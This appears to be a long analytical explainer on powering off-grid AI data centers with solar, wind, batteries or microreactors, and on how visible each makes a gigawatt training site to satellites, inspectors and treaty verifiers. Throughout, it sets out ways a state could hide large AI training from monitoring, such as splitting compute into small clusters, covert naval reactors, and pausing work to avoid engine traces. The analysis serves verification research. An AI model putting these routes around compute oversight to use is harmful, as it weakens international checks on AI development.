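# Solar, wind and microreactor power for off-grid AI data centers, and how visible each makes a gigawatt site

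## What an observer looks for when a data center makes its own power

An AI data center is one or more buildings of specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. The chips and their cooling equipment use a great deal of electricity, which most operators buy from the public grid. Some developers now plan to generate it themselves. An off-grid site generates all its own electricity and has no connection to the public grid. Nearly all the sites that make their own power today burn natural gas, which produces exhaust and heat and requires fuel deliveries, all of which outsiders can detect. Three other sources burn nothing: solar panels with battery storage, wind turbines, and microreactors, which are factory-built nuclear reactors that produce from under one to a few tens of megawatts of electricity. Whether a very large AI training run powered by one of these sources could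 go unnoticed depends on what outsiders can detect instead of exhaust.

### A constant gigawatt

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is the energy that one gigawatt delivers in an hour. A site that draws 1 GW continuously uses 24 GWh a day and 8,760 GWh a year. The difference matters most for batteries, because describing one takes both numbers. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the research firm Cleanview, describes a gas plant for Meta in Bowling Green, Ohio, that will have batteries that deliver 339 megawatts (MW) and hold 678 megawatt-hours. At full output they run down in two hours. The same energy would supply a 1 GW load for about 41 minutes.

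Analysts often count computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which needs about 1 kW including its supporting equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use a higher figure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 130 MW for 100,000 chips, or 1.3 kW per chip. A gigawatt therefore powers between 770,000 and a million H100-equivalents. A gigawatt-scale run trains one AI model on a site, or a group of sites, that continuously draws about a gigawatt.

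Operators want firm power, meaning electricity at a constant level for a stated share of the year, mainly because idle chips are expensive. Thomas puts the revenue of an AI data center at $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, so each hour without power would lose more than a million dollars. The need is more economic than physical, because a training run saves its state at intervals and can resume from the last saved point after an interruption. A patient operator could therefore tolerate gaps in solar or wind power that a service with live customers could not.

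A yard of battery containers does not prove that a data center runs on solar power, because gas-powered sites use batteries too. AI training can raise or drop its demand within seconds, faster than a gas engine can follow, so many developers pair their engines with batteries to absorb the swings. Thomas estimates that xAI aims to install roughly 1 GW of batteries beside gas turbines at Colossus, its Memphis site.

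### Who watches, and what leaves with the grid connection

A rival state may want to know how much computing another country has. If governments ever agree on limits to AI training, an inspectorate would have to check that the parties keep to them. Public researchers already follow individual sites with commercial satellite images and government filings. The satellites and other sensors that one state uses to observe another without its cooperation have long been called national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to any method that needs no consent from the suspected state, including whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence.

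Electricity use is worth watching because it rises with the amount of computing. Wasil and colleagues propose converting a site's energy use into an estimate of the operations its chips have performed. A site that draws 1 GW for 100 days uses 2,400 GWh. At 1.3 kilowatts a chip, it can run about 770,000 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, together they perform roughly 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations over the 100 days, compared with the figure of about 10<sup>25</sup> that Wasil and colleagues give for the largest models of 2024.

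The estimate is rough, as Scher and Thiergart admit, and probably good only for catching large violations. Much of the error comes from uncertainty about the chips. Scher and Thiergart cite computing per watt as improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so an analyst who misjudges the hardware's age by two years is wrong by a factor of about 2.6. That error hardly changes the conclusion for a gigawatt site, but it could for a site near a treaty limit.

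Wasil and colleagues describe two ways an observer can get the energy figure: passively, through grid data that a state obtains by espionage, and actively, with devices that measure activity on the grid. Both depend on a grid, and an off-grid site has no utility meter, no bill and no place in the queue for a connection. Where such a queue exists, it can provide a lot of information. According to Thomas, the Texas grid operator reported about 226 GW of large customers waiting in its queue in late 2025.

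An inspector with a right of entry loses much less information when a site goes off-grid. Scher and Thiergart describe a check they call power accounting, in which the inspector compares a site's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. A meter at the generators works as well for this as one at a substation. Going off-grid mostly affects observers who must stay outside the fence, who then have to rely on physical traces.

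### Plant traces and load traces

For a site that burns gas or diesel, the physical traces are plentiful. The term combustion signature covers them:

- exhaust gases, mainly carbon dioxide and water vapor, with nitrogen oxides that form in hot flames;
- hot stacks, which stand out in infrared images;
- fuel deliveries, by pipeline or by a steady stream of trucks;
- air permits, in which American developers often have to name the engines they will install.

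An observer can also look for complaints from neighbors. In July 2026 the gas turbines of a small off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours, and the site ran on backup diesel generators. Residents complained of burning lungs and of noise at 60 decibels, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*.

These traces all come from the power plant, but the computing load leaves others, whatever its power source. The halls that house the chips need large roofs and rows of cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a 1 GW load has to shed about 1 GW of heat. Somebody also has to buy and ship the chips, and hundreds of people know about the project.

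Changing the power source changes the traces of the plant but not those of the load. An operator who replaces gas with solar and batteries no longer has exhaust or a pipeline, but needs a great deal of land and very large equipment orders. Wind towers spread over an even wider area. Microreactors need little land, but governments license their nuclear fuel and inspectors account for it. Heat is the only trace that the plant and the load share. A gas plant that turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off as much heat as the halls it powers, while a solar field adds no comparable heat source.

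Wasil and colleagues point out that commercial satellites resolve objects smaller than a meter and could identify specialized cooling units. They also expect infrared images to reveal computing hidden from ordinary cameras. Scher and Thiergart suggest steady temperature as a more specific clue, because a data center's chips run and need cooling around the clock, which may keep the site within a narrow temperature range day and night. They also warn that a satellite image is unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from other data centers, and may not even distinguish a data center from a factory. A large power plant with no visible customer would help resolve this uncertainty, which is one reason to examine the plant and the data center together.

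### How much weight the verification literature gives to power

Researchers who study how to verify agreements on AI disagree about how useful evidence of power use is. Wasil and colleagues are the most hopeful. They include energy monitoring and remote sensing among ten methods that together might catch unauthorized data centers. As a precedent, they cite economic researchers who have compared China's energy use with its reported growth to question the growth figures. They concede that a determined state could disguise a data center as another energy-intensive facility or divide the computing among several smaller sites.

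Scher and Thiergart write that surveillance of power grids and off-grid generation could detect large AI data centers, but they see naval reactors as a possible exception. The largest, on aircraft carriers, produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and the United States has at least 100 naval reactors in all. They conclude from this that a state might generate substantial power covertly. Setting up hundreds of megawatts would not be trivial, but it seems feasible to them. They base this on what the reactors can produce and do not address what an outsider might see of the fuel, heat or building work. Their argument also fits their example of 100,000 H100s better than a gigawatt site, which would need five carrier-size reactors at 200 MW each, with none in reserve.

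Scher and Thiergart would generally rather track chips than data centers. They argue that twenty clusters of 5,000 H100s could share one training run, with each cluster drawing only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes and too little for its power use to reveal it. This is a strong objection to any scheme that relies on electricity alone. It is somewhat weaker for larger runs, because a gigawatt-scale run divided this way would need 150 to 200 such clusters, each with its own builders, cooling and data links. Scher and Thiergart also expect the largest data centers to keep needing large amounts of power.

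*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies less on outside observation than either. It proposes six layers of verification, each meant to establish compliance on its own: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. It includes satellite and infrared images, public information, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, because each covers too little or a determined state could get around it.

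Baker and colleagues keep the supplements because an effort to avoid one check can set off another. This is the most useful idea in this literature for judging power sources. In their example, a state that hides a data center from satellites by building it under water may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose employees might talk. The same reasoning applies to power plants. A developer without a gas pipeline leaves no pipeline to find, but must get hundreds of thousands of solar panels, or dozens of reactors and their fuel, from suppliers. So besides checking whether a source has a combustion signature, an analyst has to ask what replaced combustion and who else would know about it.

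### Gas as the baseline

In practice, nearly all data centers that make their own power burn gas. By mid-2026 Thomas had identified 59 data center projects in the United States with plans to generate about 90 GW of their own power, more than a quarter of the country's planned data center capacity. Developers had announced 92% of the projects since the start of 2025. Only about 2 GW was running, at four projects, and three quarters of that belonged to xAI. Another 1.2% of the total was under construction, 36% had permits, and the remaining 60% was only announced or in early planning.

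The industry calls this generation "behind-the-meter", meaning that it sits on the customer's side of the utility's meter. The category is wider than off-grid, since many of the developers want gas engines now and a grid connection later. Axios cites a narrower count, by the risk analysis firm Occam Edge, of 12 projects with 10.6 GW where on-site power is the main supply. Developers plan a few sites with no utility connection, including the Monarch campus in West Virginia, with 2 GW of Caterpillar engines in its first phase, and the Joule campus in Utah.

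Several developers promise wind, solar or nuclear power as well, but Thomas found that they almost always build gas first. Fermi America, a Texas company, has announced plans for four nuclear reactors and published pictures of a campus with wind turbines, solar arrays and batteries, but its first 2 GW of generation is entirely gas. Reliance on gas also narrows the area an observer has to search. Five states hold 83% of the planned capacity, and Thomas finds that closeness to gas fields is one of two things the leading states share. A site that runs on solar, wind or nuclear power need not be near a gas field.

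Thomas's method shows how much an outsider can learn from open sources. Cleanview went through hundreds of permits, company filings and press releases, using air permits to find the turbine models and capacities that press releases left out. It then checked progress in high-resolution Airbus images. In May 2026, 18 of 32 planned engines were visible at a site in New Albany, Ohio. But American developers file these documents because the law requires it, and a state that wanted to keep a site secret would be unlikely to publish its air permits. The count also leaves out any project that left no record, and it provides no way to estimate how many there are.

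### Fuel cells and Project Jupiter

A solid oxide fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas without a flame. Oxygen passes through a hot ceramic layer and reacts with the fuel on the other side, which drives a current. Bloom Energy, the leading manufacturer, sells cells that by Thomas's account emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than gas turbines, so an observer who relied on that pollutant would lose most of the signal. But the cells still emit carbon dioxide, and the site still needs a supply of natural gas.

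Project Jupiter, a data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI in southern New Mexico, is the largest test so far. Oracle applied in June to use Bloom fuel cells instead of the gas turbines and diesel generators in its first design, according to *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions* (Lopez, 2026). The plan calls for up to 2.45 GW. The fuel would come through a new pipeline with a capacity of 400,000 dekatherms a day, according to federal filings cited in *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (KANW, 2026).

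That number is enough to estimate the plant's size. A dekatherm is about 0.293 megawatt-hours of heat, so the pipeline would carry 117 GWh a day, a steady 4.9 GW. Turbines, engines and fuel cells convert very roughly 40% to 50% of that heat into electricity, which gives 2 to 2.4 GW. Using that much gas would emit about 8.5 million US tons of carbon dioxide a year, close to the 8.8 million tons of potential emissions that Willis (2026) reported for the site in *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits*. Willis also noted that the renewable energy Oracle plans to add may not power the site directly.

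The pipeline also generated public records. The Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline* records federal permission to cross 16 miles of public land. New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused a crossing of about 0.6 miles of state land in March 2026. She refused it again on July 14, according to the New Mexico State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request* (2026). D’Ammassa (2026), in *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*, gives the reasons as minimal revenue and environmental concerns. The refusals were holding up a plant of more than 2 GW, even though Oracle had by then replaced the turbines with fuel cells.

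By October, Oracle was considering trucking in natural gas, according to *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). A road tanker of liquefied gas holds the equivalent of roughly a million cubic feet, so replacing the whole pipeline would take some 400 to 500 loads a day, and that traffic would be far easier to see than a buried pipe.

The cells also need an air permit. Later that month, Oracle and its partner proposed a design that would lower the permitted greenhouse gas emissions by more than 3 million tons a year, leaving several million (WebWire, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*). An observer should group gas-fed fuel cells with turbines and engines because, although they remove most of one pollutant, they still need a fuel supply, emit carbon dioxide and require permit paperwork. In early November, when the state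 and the developers asked to postpone the public hearing on the permit, Gentin (2026) reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the buildings already standing had no power.

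## How much solar, wind and storage a constant gigawatt needs

A gas plant for a 1 GW load needs about 1 GW of engines and some spares. A solar plant for the same load needs five to seven times as much generating capacity and a battery that can run the site all night, and it still falls short on some days. The size of the plant determines how much an observer can see and how much equipment someone had to order. The shortfall is also worth calculating because the site might burn fuel to fill it.

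### From daily energy to panels and batteries

A site that draws a constant gigawatt uses 24 GWh a day. Solar panels reach their rated output only in strong sunlight, and their capacity factor is their average output as a share of that rating. Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run ‘close to 24/365’* (2025), by researchers at the energy think tank Ember, gives a world average of 21%. If we round that to 20%, each gigawatt of panels produces 4.8 GWh a day, so it takes 5 GW to produce 24 GWh.

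Most of that electricity arrives around midday. In winter the middle latitudes have about 15 hours of darkness, during which the site uses 15 GWh. Operators avoid filling or emptying a battery completely, to preserve its performance, so Ember allows 17 GWh. The battery has to charge faster than it discharges, because around noon 6 GW of panels can produce 5 GW more than the site uses, and the battery has only a few hours to store the surplus. A typical large battery can fill or empty in about four hours, so one that holds 17 GWh can charge at up to 4.25 GW.

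A battery returns about 90% of the electricity that goes into it, so getting 15 GWh out takes 16.7 GWh of charging. The site also uses 9 GWh directly during the day, so the panels have to produce 25.7 GWh in total, which takes 5.4 GW of solar capacity.

Converting the electricity loses some more. Panels, batteries and chips all run on direct current (DC), but a conventional data center distributes alternating current (AC). In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) modeled off-grid training sites across the continental United States and counted the loss at every conversion. In their AC design, an inverter turns the panels' output into AC, one transformer raises it to 34,500 volts, another lowers it to 480, and power supplies turn it back into DC for the chips. If each of these four steps lost 2%, the site would need about 5.8 GW of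 panels. Engineers write this as 5.8 GWdc to show that it measures output before any conversion to AC.

The load is not perfectly flat. Newkirk and colleagues model eight-chip H100 servers that each average 7.3 kW during training and peak at 8.5 kW. They size the power system for that peak plus cooling in nearly the worst hour of the year, with a further 5% margin. By that rule, a site that averages 1 GW needs cables and converters for at least 1.2 GW, but it uses about the same amount of energy and so needs about the same number of panels.

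### What the sizing studies found

According to Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), each kilowatt of constant load on an average day in Las Vegas requires 5 kW of panels and 17 kWh of battery. That is slightly less than the calculation above, as expected in a desert, where panels average more than 20% of their rated output. Year-round supply is harder, so for a 1 GW load Ember raised the panels from 5 GW to 6 GW and tested them with a 17 GWh battery against the weather of 2005 to 2023 in 12 cities.

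The plant supplied 99% of a constant gigawatt in Muscat, Oman, and 97% in Las Vegas, but the same equipment supplied only 62% in Birmingham, England. In Muscat, it could deliver the full gigawatt for 18 hours on the cloudiest day of the year. The shortfalls came between November and January in Madrid, and during the summer monsoon in Hyderabad. Ember concludes that clouds are a bigger obstacle than night, because night ends after a known number of hours and a cloudy spell can last for days.

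*24/7 renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), sets a reliability target of 95% and uses a computer model to find the cheapest plant that meets it, rather than fixing the equipment and measuring the result. It defines reliability as the share of a year's electricity demand that the plant supplies, so the 95% refers to energy, not hours. The model runs through a year hour by hour, adding panels and four-hour batteries, while an imaginary generator that costs nothing covers the remaining 5%.

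Dardour and colleagues' example is a 100 MW solar plant in Las Vegas, which needs 62 MW of extra panels and 592 MWh of batteries. The load is the original plant's average output, not 100 MW. If sun-tracking panels there average 25% to 30% of their rating, the load is 25 to 30 MW. At the same proportions, a 1 GW load needs 5.4 to 6.5 GW of panels and 20 to 24 GWh of batteries. That is close to Ember's plant, though with more storage for a lower target. Weather may explain some of the difference, since Dardour and colleagues used data from 2019 alone. A project in Abu Dhabi meant to deliver a steady gigawatt to the grid has similar proportions, with 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries.

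Supplying a constant load from solar takes both batteries and extra panels. Ember's *Harnessing the Sun*, a later atlas of 5,000 regions, found that panels without a battery never supply more than about 47% of a constant load, even when panel capacity is twenty times the load. Batteries without extra panels reach a limit that Dardour and colleagues call the "battery wall" and put at about 86% in Las Vegas. Their basic plant produces only as much in a year as the load uses, so any summer surplus would have to stay in the battery until winter. Extra panels help because they also raise output on dull days.

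All these figures come from models. Carbon Brief lists Moro Hub, a 100 MW data center in the United Arab Emirates, as running entirely on solar power. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, found few details about how Moro Hub operates and knew of no data center running on its own solar plant in the way these studies propose. An analyst therefore has no operating site to use as a template and has to rely on calculations.

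### The missing 3%

The energy shortfall in Las Vegas depends on what Ember's 97% measures. Most passages, including the chart captions in Carbon Brief, describe it as the share of hours in which the plant delivers the full gigawatt. One passage treats it as a capacity factor, which would make it a share of energy.

If the figure measures energy, the plant falls short by 3% of 8,760 GWh, or about 263 GWh a year. If it measures hours, which seems more likely, the plant falls short in about 263 hours a year, or 11 days. The panels or the battery usually still supply some power in those hours, so the missing energy would be less than 263 GWh.

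The 263 GWh is about fifteen times what the 17 GWh battery holds, but the battery refills between cloudy spells, so it only needs to cover the shortfall in the worst one. If a storm cuts the output of 6 GW of panels to 30% of its average for three days, the panels produce about 8.6 GWh a day and the site falls 46 GWh short in total. A full battery covers 17 GWh of that and leaves 29 GWh. Nine such storms would leave a total of about 263 GWh uncovered.

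Dardour and colleagues compared solar projects in China and the United States, assuming identical costs so that only the weather differed. The extra cost of constant supply rose most closely with the size of the year's worst energy shortfall and the length of the longest one. Average sunlight over the year explained little once they accounted for these shortfalls. Ranking sites by average sunlight could therefore overrate a place that is bright for most of the year but overcast for two weeks in January. One year of weather data can also miss the worst shortfall, and Dardour and colleagues recommend testing any real site against several years of data.

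### What wind adds in a dark winter

Wind turbines have a higher capacity factor than solar panels, averaging 34% worldwide in 2024 according to Dardour and colleagues. A site that averages 1 GW would need about 3 GW of turbines, before any allowance for calm weather. But wind is harder to make constant than solar, because the sun returns each morning, while a calm spell can last several days even in a windy place, much longer than a battery sized for one night can cover.

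Turbines are most useful when combined with solar panels. Dardour and colleagues estimate that at a windy site in Namibia, a 95% supply costs $95 per megawatt-hour (MWh) from turbines and batteries, and $60 with some solar panels included. Low wind and low sun seldom coincide. Dardour and colleagues cite an estimate that the United Kingdom has both on only 2% of days, or about seven a year.

Adding wind to solar and batteries helps most far from the equator. *Solar and batteries can power the world* (Brown, 2026) calculated the cheapest solar and battery supply for more than 9,000 places. Raising the share of demand met from 90% to 95% or 99% was difficult in high northern regions because their winters have so little sunshine. Adding wind lowered costs particularly in those regions, because their winters are also windier. A solar plant near Birmingham with no turbines would be an odd choice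 for a constant load, so an analyst who found one should look for another source of power on the site.

Even with wind, a data center in a Nordic climate needs solar and wind capacity about seven times its load, LUT University (2026) in Finland found. The study modeled a continuous 1 GW supply for an off-grid site, according to pv magazine's *Renewables-powered data centers feasible with sevenfold solar and wind overbuild, study finds*. Much of the electricity is wasted when sun and wind are strong. The LUT researchers concluded that wind, sun and batteries could not guarantee an uninterrupted supply at any practical size, so they included a backup plant that burns biogas or hydrogen made with renewable power and can carry the full load through long periods of calm and cloud. The model leaves out cooling and fast changes in the load, so it is better evidence about the effects of weather than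 about how a real data center would behave.

### More equipment, hydrogen or engines

An operator can close the gap by adding batteries or panels. Getting through the three-day storm above would take a 46 GWh battery instead of a 17 GWh one. At the installed price of about $125 per kilowatt-hour in pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds “anytime electricity” from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025), the extra 29 GWh would cost $3.6 billion and would be needed only a few times a year. Covering the storm with panels alone would take about 17 GW, nearly three times as many as Ember's plant has.

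Ember's atlas puts the cost of going from 95% to 99% at around $15 per MWh in most places, and the last step to 100% at more than three or four times that. For a gigawatt, the first step costs about $130 million a year and saves 4% of the year's computing, worth $400 million or more at Thomas's estimate of $10–12 billion in revenue per gigawatt. The last step costs upward of $400 million and saves only $100–120 million in revenue. A commercial site running on solar and batteries alone would probably stop near 99%.

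A solar data center can be worth building even if its electricity is expensive, because leaving chips idle until power arrives is so expensive. Newkirk and colleagues find that using DC throughout lowers the lifetime cost of solar power by 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, on average. These figures imply an average of about $500 per MWh for the AC version, several times Ember's $104 for 97% of a constant supply in Las Vegas, though the average covers the whole country, including places with poor winter sun. When the researchers counted the computing a site loses while it waits for a grid connection or gas turbines, all-DC solar plants became the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants arrive faster than expected.

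Hydrogen can store surplus electricity from the sunny months for use in the dark ones. An electrolyzer uses the surplus to split water, and fuel cells later turn the hydrogen back into electricity. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) estimates that a 1 GW AI data center storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns would save $1.1 billion a year compared with using batteries alone. That is about $125 per MWh the site uses, more than the entire cost of Ember's 97% supply, which suggests how expensive it is to cover the last few percent with batteries.

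If hydrogen storage returns about a third of the electricity put into it, supplying 263 GWh takes about 750 GWh of surplus. Hydrogen fuel cells give off heat and water vapor but no carbon dioxide, so this design covers the shortfall without a combustion signature. It needs electrolyzers, gas compressors and a suitable bed of salt. Many regions lack such salt beds, and an observer can use a geological map to see where this kind of storage is possible.

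Engines are the usual solution. Reinhardt recommends getting 90% of a site's energy from the sun and 10% from natural gas, because the gas saves so much on batteries. According to Brown's formula, engines add 11.5 + 0.6*x* euros to the cost of each MWh, where *x* is the percentage of energy they supply. The first term is the cost of engines that can carry the full load, and the second is the cost of their fuel. At 3%, the total is €13.30 per MWh, or €117 million a year for a gigawatt, of which only about €16 million is fuel.

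Most of the cost is in owning the engines, so an operator saves little by running them less. The site also needs nearly as many engines as a gas-powered one, because the battery can be empty when the panels produce almost nothing. Solar power therefore removes most of the fuel and exhaust from a site with backup engines, but the site still needs engine halls, stacks, engine orders and, in the United States, air permits.

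The signs of fuel use depend on how much the site burns. Gas engines with the 50% efficiency Brown assumes would emit about 100,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year to produce 263 GWh, 3% of what they would emit if they ran constantly. Diesel engines at 40% efficiency would need about 66 million liters, or some 2,200 road tankers. A single three-day storm would use about 240 tankers of diesel, so the site would need a large tank farm or a busy road. Under Reinhardt's 10% rule, the engines would supply 876 GWh a year, more than three times as much.

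Exhaust from backup engines is harder to detect by satellite because the engines run mostly during or just after long cloudy spells, and an infrared camera cannot see a hot stack through thick cloud. An observer would do better to look for the engines and fuel tanks on a clear day, or for heat from the regular tests operators have to run to be sure the engines work.

### Pausing the computation

An operator can also pause some computing when power is short. EPFL (2026), a Swiss university, lists AI training, backups and data analysis among the tasks that data centers can move to windy and sunny periods. *Powering Flexible Data Centers with Off-Grid Renewable Hybrid Power Plants*, a thesis from Delft, divides computing into work that needs constant power, work that can shift within a day or a week, and work that runs only when there is spare power. A chatbot needs constant power, but a training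 run can wait because it resumes from its last saved state and loses almost no work.

It does lose time. With power in 97% of hours, a run that needs a full year of computing takes about 11 days longer. The delay to a shorter run depends on the season, and a 100-day run over a cloudy winter could lose far more than three days. In Birmingham, with power in 62% of hours, a 100-day run would take about 160 days on average, and longer if it started in October. The operator could shorten the delay by running some of the chips on whatever power the panels still produce.

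The LUT study also modeled a flexible site that needs the equivalent of only 8,000 hours at full power a year, which leaves 760 hours, or about 32 days, without supply. According to TaiyangNews' *LUT Study*, this lowers the cost of electricity by 15% to 24% because the site relies less on the backup plant. At the €103–121 per MWh that LUT University gives for constant supply, the operator would save €135 million to €255 million a year. But at Thomas's figures, a commercial operator would lose roughly a billion dollars in revenue from 760 hours of lost computing.

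Even the 263 hours of pauses in Las Vegas would cost a company $300–360 million in revenue, about three times as much as owning and fueling backup engines. A company with a solar site will therefore almost certainly install engines, and an observer should expect to find them. A government that trains a model for its own use would lose no revenue, but its chips would still lose value while idle. Reinhardt estimates that a 500 MW site would cost $25–30 billion to build and equip, so a gigawatt site would cost $50–60 billion. If that is spread over five years, 3% idle time would cost $300–360 million a year, the same as the company's lost revenue. A government might still accept that cost if it had a strong reason to avoid engines.

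A site that pauses has no stacks, fuel tanks or tankers. It would also lack the steady temperature that Scher and Thiergart suggest as a sign of a data center. An observer with infrared images could instead look for halls that cool after several overcast days and warm again once solar power has recharged the battery.

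## Finding solar fields, battery yards and wind turbines in satellite images

An off-grid solar plant that can supply a constant gigawatt covers about as much ground as Manhattan. Satellites photograph nearly all the world's land every few days, and several groups use software to map solar plants in the images. These groups would almost certainly find one this large. The country it is in mostly determines whether an analyst would then pick it out from the 100,000 others on the map.

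### From gigawatts to square kilometers

Bolinger and Bolinger, in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, measured how much land American solar plants occupy. They identified 736 plants in satellite images, 92% of the large ones that began operating between 2007 and 2019. They outlined each field of panels and divided the plant's DC capacity by the area inside. By 2019 the median was 0.35 MWdc per acre for fixed-tilt panels and 0.24 for panels that follow the sun. Tracking panels need wider gaps between rows, which would otherwise shade one another in the morning and evening.

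Supplying a constant gigawatt in a desert takes about 5.2 GWdc of solar panels. At these densities, they would cover 60 square kilometers (km²) if fixed or 88 km² if mounted on trackers. The 6 GW plant that Ember tested would cover 69 km² with fixed panels or 101 km² with trackers.

Fixed panels save less land than those figures suggest, because each one produces less electricity than a tracking panel. An acre of fixed panels yields 447 MWh a year, and an acre of trackers yields 394 MWh. A gigawatt load uses 8,760 GWh a year, which would take 79 km² of fixed panels or 90 km² of trackers at typical American sites, before any overbuild.

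The outlines also leave out the rest of the property. At the Copper Mountain 3 plant in Nevada, the panels stand on 945 acres of a 1,375-acre lease. The lease boundary does not show in the image, so Bolinger and Bolinger had to get it from the city that owns the land. An observer can measure the panels from above but needs land records to learn how much room the operator has to expand.

### The Abu Dhabi plant

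The closest real example is a 5.2 GWdc solar project in Abu Dhabi. Masdar, a state-owned renewable energy company, is building it with 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant gigawatt to the public grid. In January 2025 the plan spread the project over 90 km² of desert, according to ESS News' *Masdar, EWEC announce 5 GW/19 GWh solar-plus-storage project in Abu Dhabi* (2025). That is almost exactly the area calculated from the American density for trackers.

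The plant has since become more compact. In July 2026 MEES, a Middle East energy newsletter, reported that Masdar was building it on 60 km² beside the existing 1.58 GW Al Dhafra solar plant, after first choosing a site farther south. The panels will sit on trackers, according to Modern Power Systems, yet the plant will fit as many megawatts into an acre as American plants with fixed panels did in 2019.

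Better panels probably explain most of this. The median power density of American tracking solar plants rose 43% between 2011 and 2019. If it kept rising at that rate until 2026, 5.2 GWdc of panels would need about 64 km².

Masdar broke ground on the solar project in October 2025, completed the $6.1 billion financing in July 2026 and expects to start operating in 2027 (Masdar, 2026). Nine months after the groundbreaking, satellite images showed crews still clearing the site for the panels, according to MEES.

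An analyst who finds an unfamiliar solar field has to estimate its power from its area, and an outdated figure for power per unit area makes the estimate much too low. At the 2019 figure for trackers, 60 km² would hold only 3.6 GWdc, enough for a constant load of about 700 MW. Sharper images reduce the error. *A solar panel dataset of very high resolution satellite imagery* (Clark and Pacifici, 2023) uses commercial images with pixels 31 centimeters across. At that resolution, an analyst can measure the rows of panels and the gaps between them instead of relying on an average.

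### The battery yard

Batteries take up very little of the site. The Land Art Generator Initiative's *How to Power a 2.2 GW A.I. Data Center* is a thought experiment about running Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana on solar, wind and batteries alone. It fits 10 GWh of batteries into 0.10 km². At the same density, the 19 GWh in Abu Dhabi would need 0.19 km², about 0.3% of the plant's area.

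Fitting 19 GWh of batteries into about 0.19 km² would be tight. A standard 20-foot battery container holds about 5 MWh, so 19 GWh takes about 3,800 of them. Each container covers about 15 square meters, and the yard would have 50 square meters per container for the container itself and its share of the roads, electrical equipment and gaps that keep a fire from spreading. A yard five times as large would still cover less than 1 km².

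An analyst can nevertheless learn more about the plant's purpose from the batteries than from the panels. A battery container is smaller than one pixel in the free images that most mapping software uses, but it measures about 20 pixels by 8 in a 31-centimeter image. An analyst can therefore count the containers and estimate the storage at 5 MWh per container. In Abu Dhabi, the result would be enough to supply 1 GW for 19 hours. A plant that sells electricity only during the day doesn't need that much storage, so the batteries show that the owner has to supply somebody at night.

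### Turbines, roads and shadows

Wind turbines disturb little ground but stand far apart, so the whole site is much larger than the area they disturb. The Land Art Generator Initiative estimates that the pads, access roads and substations for 5 GW of turbines would occupy about 28 km². Farming could continue on more than 90% of the whole site.

A wind-powered site that uses a constant gigawatt needs about 4 GW of turbines, or 800 machines of 5 MW each, if they average 34% of their rated output and produce 35% more energy over a year than the site uses. Each rotor is about 160 meters across. Developers commonly leave about five rotor diameters between neighbors in a row and eight between rows to keep turbines out of one another's turbulence, which gives each turbine about 1 km². The site extends over 820 km², a square nearly 29 km on a side, but construction disturbs only about 22 km² of it.

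These figures are low for firm power, because a 35% surplus would not keep the site running through several calm days. The Land Art Generator Initiative's own mix of wind and solar has the same weakness, because its battery would run the campus for only four and a half hours. The LUT researchers found that a Nordic site needs solar and wind capacity seven times its load. If half of that capacity were wind, a gigawatt site would have 700 turbines spread over about 720 km², and about 40 km² of panels at the Abu Dhabi density.

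Solar panels stand only a few meters off the ground, so a person at the fence may see just the first rows. A 5 MW turbine reaches about 200 meters at the tip of its blade, and people can see it from 20 km away in clear weather. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, the turbine's shadow is about 350 meters long and is often easier to see in a satellite image than the tower. Crews also need roads to bring in blades about 80 meters long. Linking 800 turbines that stand 800 meters apart takes more than 600 km of road, and bare gravel shows up well against fields or grassland.

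Radar can also detect wind turbines. The blade tips move at about 300 km an hour, so radars that detect aircraft by their motion can detect the blades too. Over flat land, a ground radar with its antenna 20 meters up has a line of sight to the top of a 200-meter turbine up to about 75 km away, so a neighboring country could detect a wind farm near its border. Radar satellites can detect the steel towers of wind farms farther inland, even at night and through cloud.

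Aviation authorities keep records of tall structures because pilots must avoid them. In the United States, developers must notify the Federal Aviation Administration before building anything taller than 200 feet (61 meters), and the agency publishes a file of known obstacles. International standards generally treat structures of 150 meters or more as obstacles that need marking or lights. A government could leave its turbines out of the published data to hide them, but an analyst who compared the data with satellite images would find hundreds of unlisted towers.

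### How software finds a solar field

Three groups have published worldwide maps of solar plants. Kruitwagen, Story and colleagues mapped the plants visible by 2018 in *A global inventory of photovoltaic solar energy generating units* (2021). The nonprofit energy analysis group TransitionZero built on their method in *Introducing TZ-SAM* (2024) and updates its map every quarter. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues used sharper images than TransitionZero's in *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) and also mapped wind turbines.

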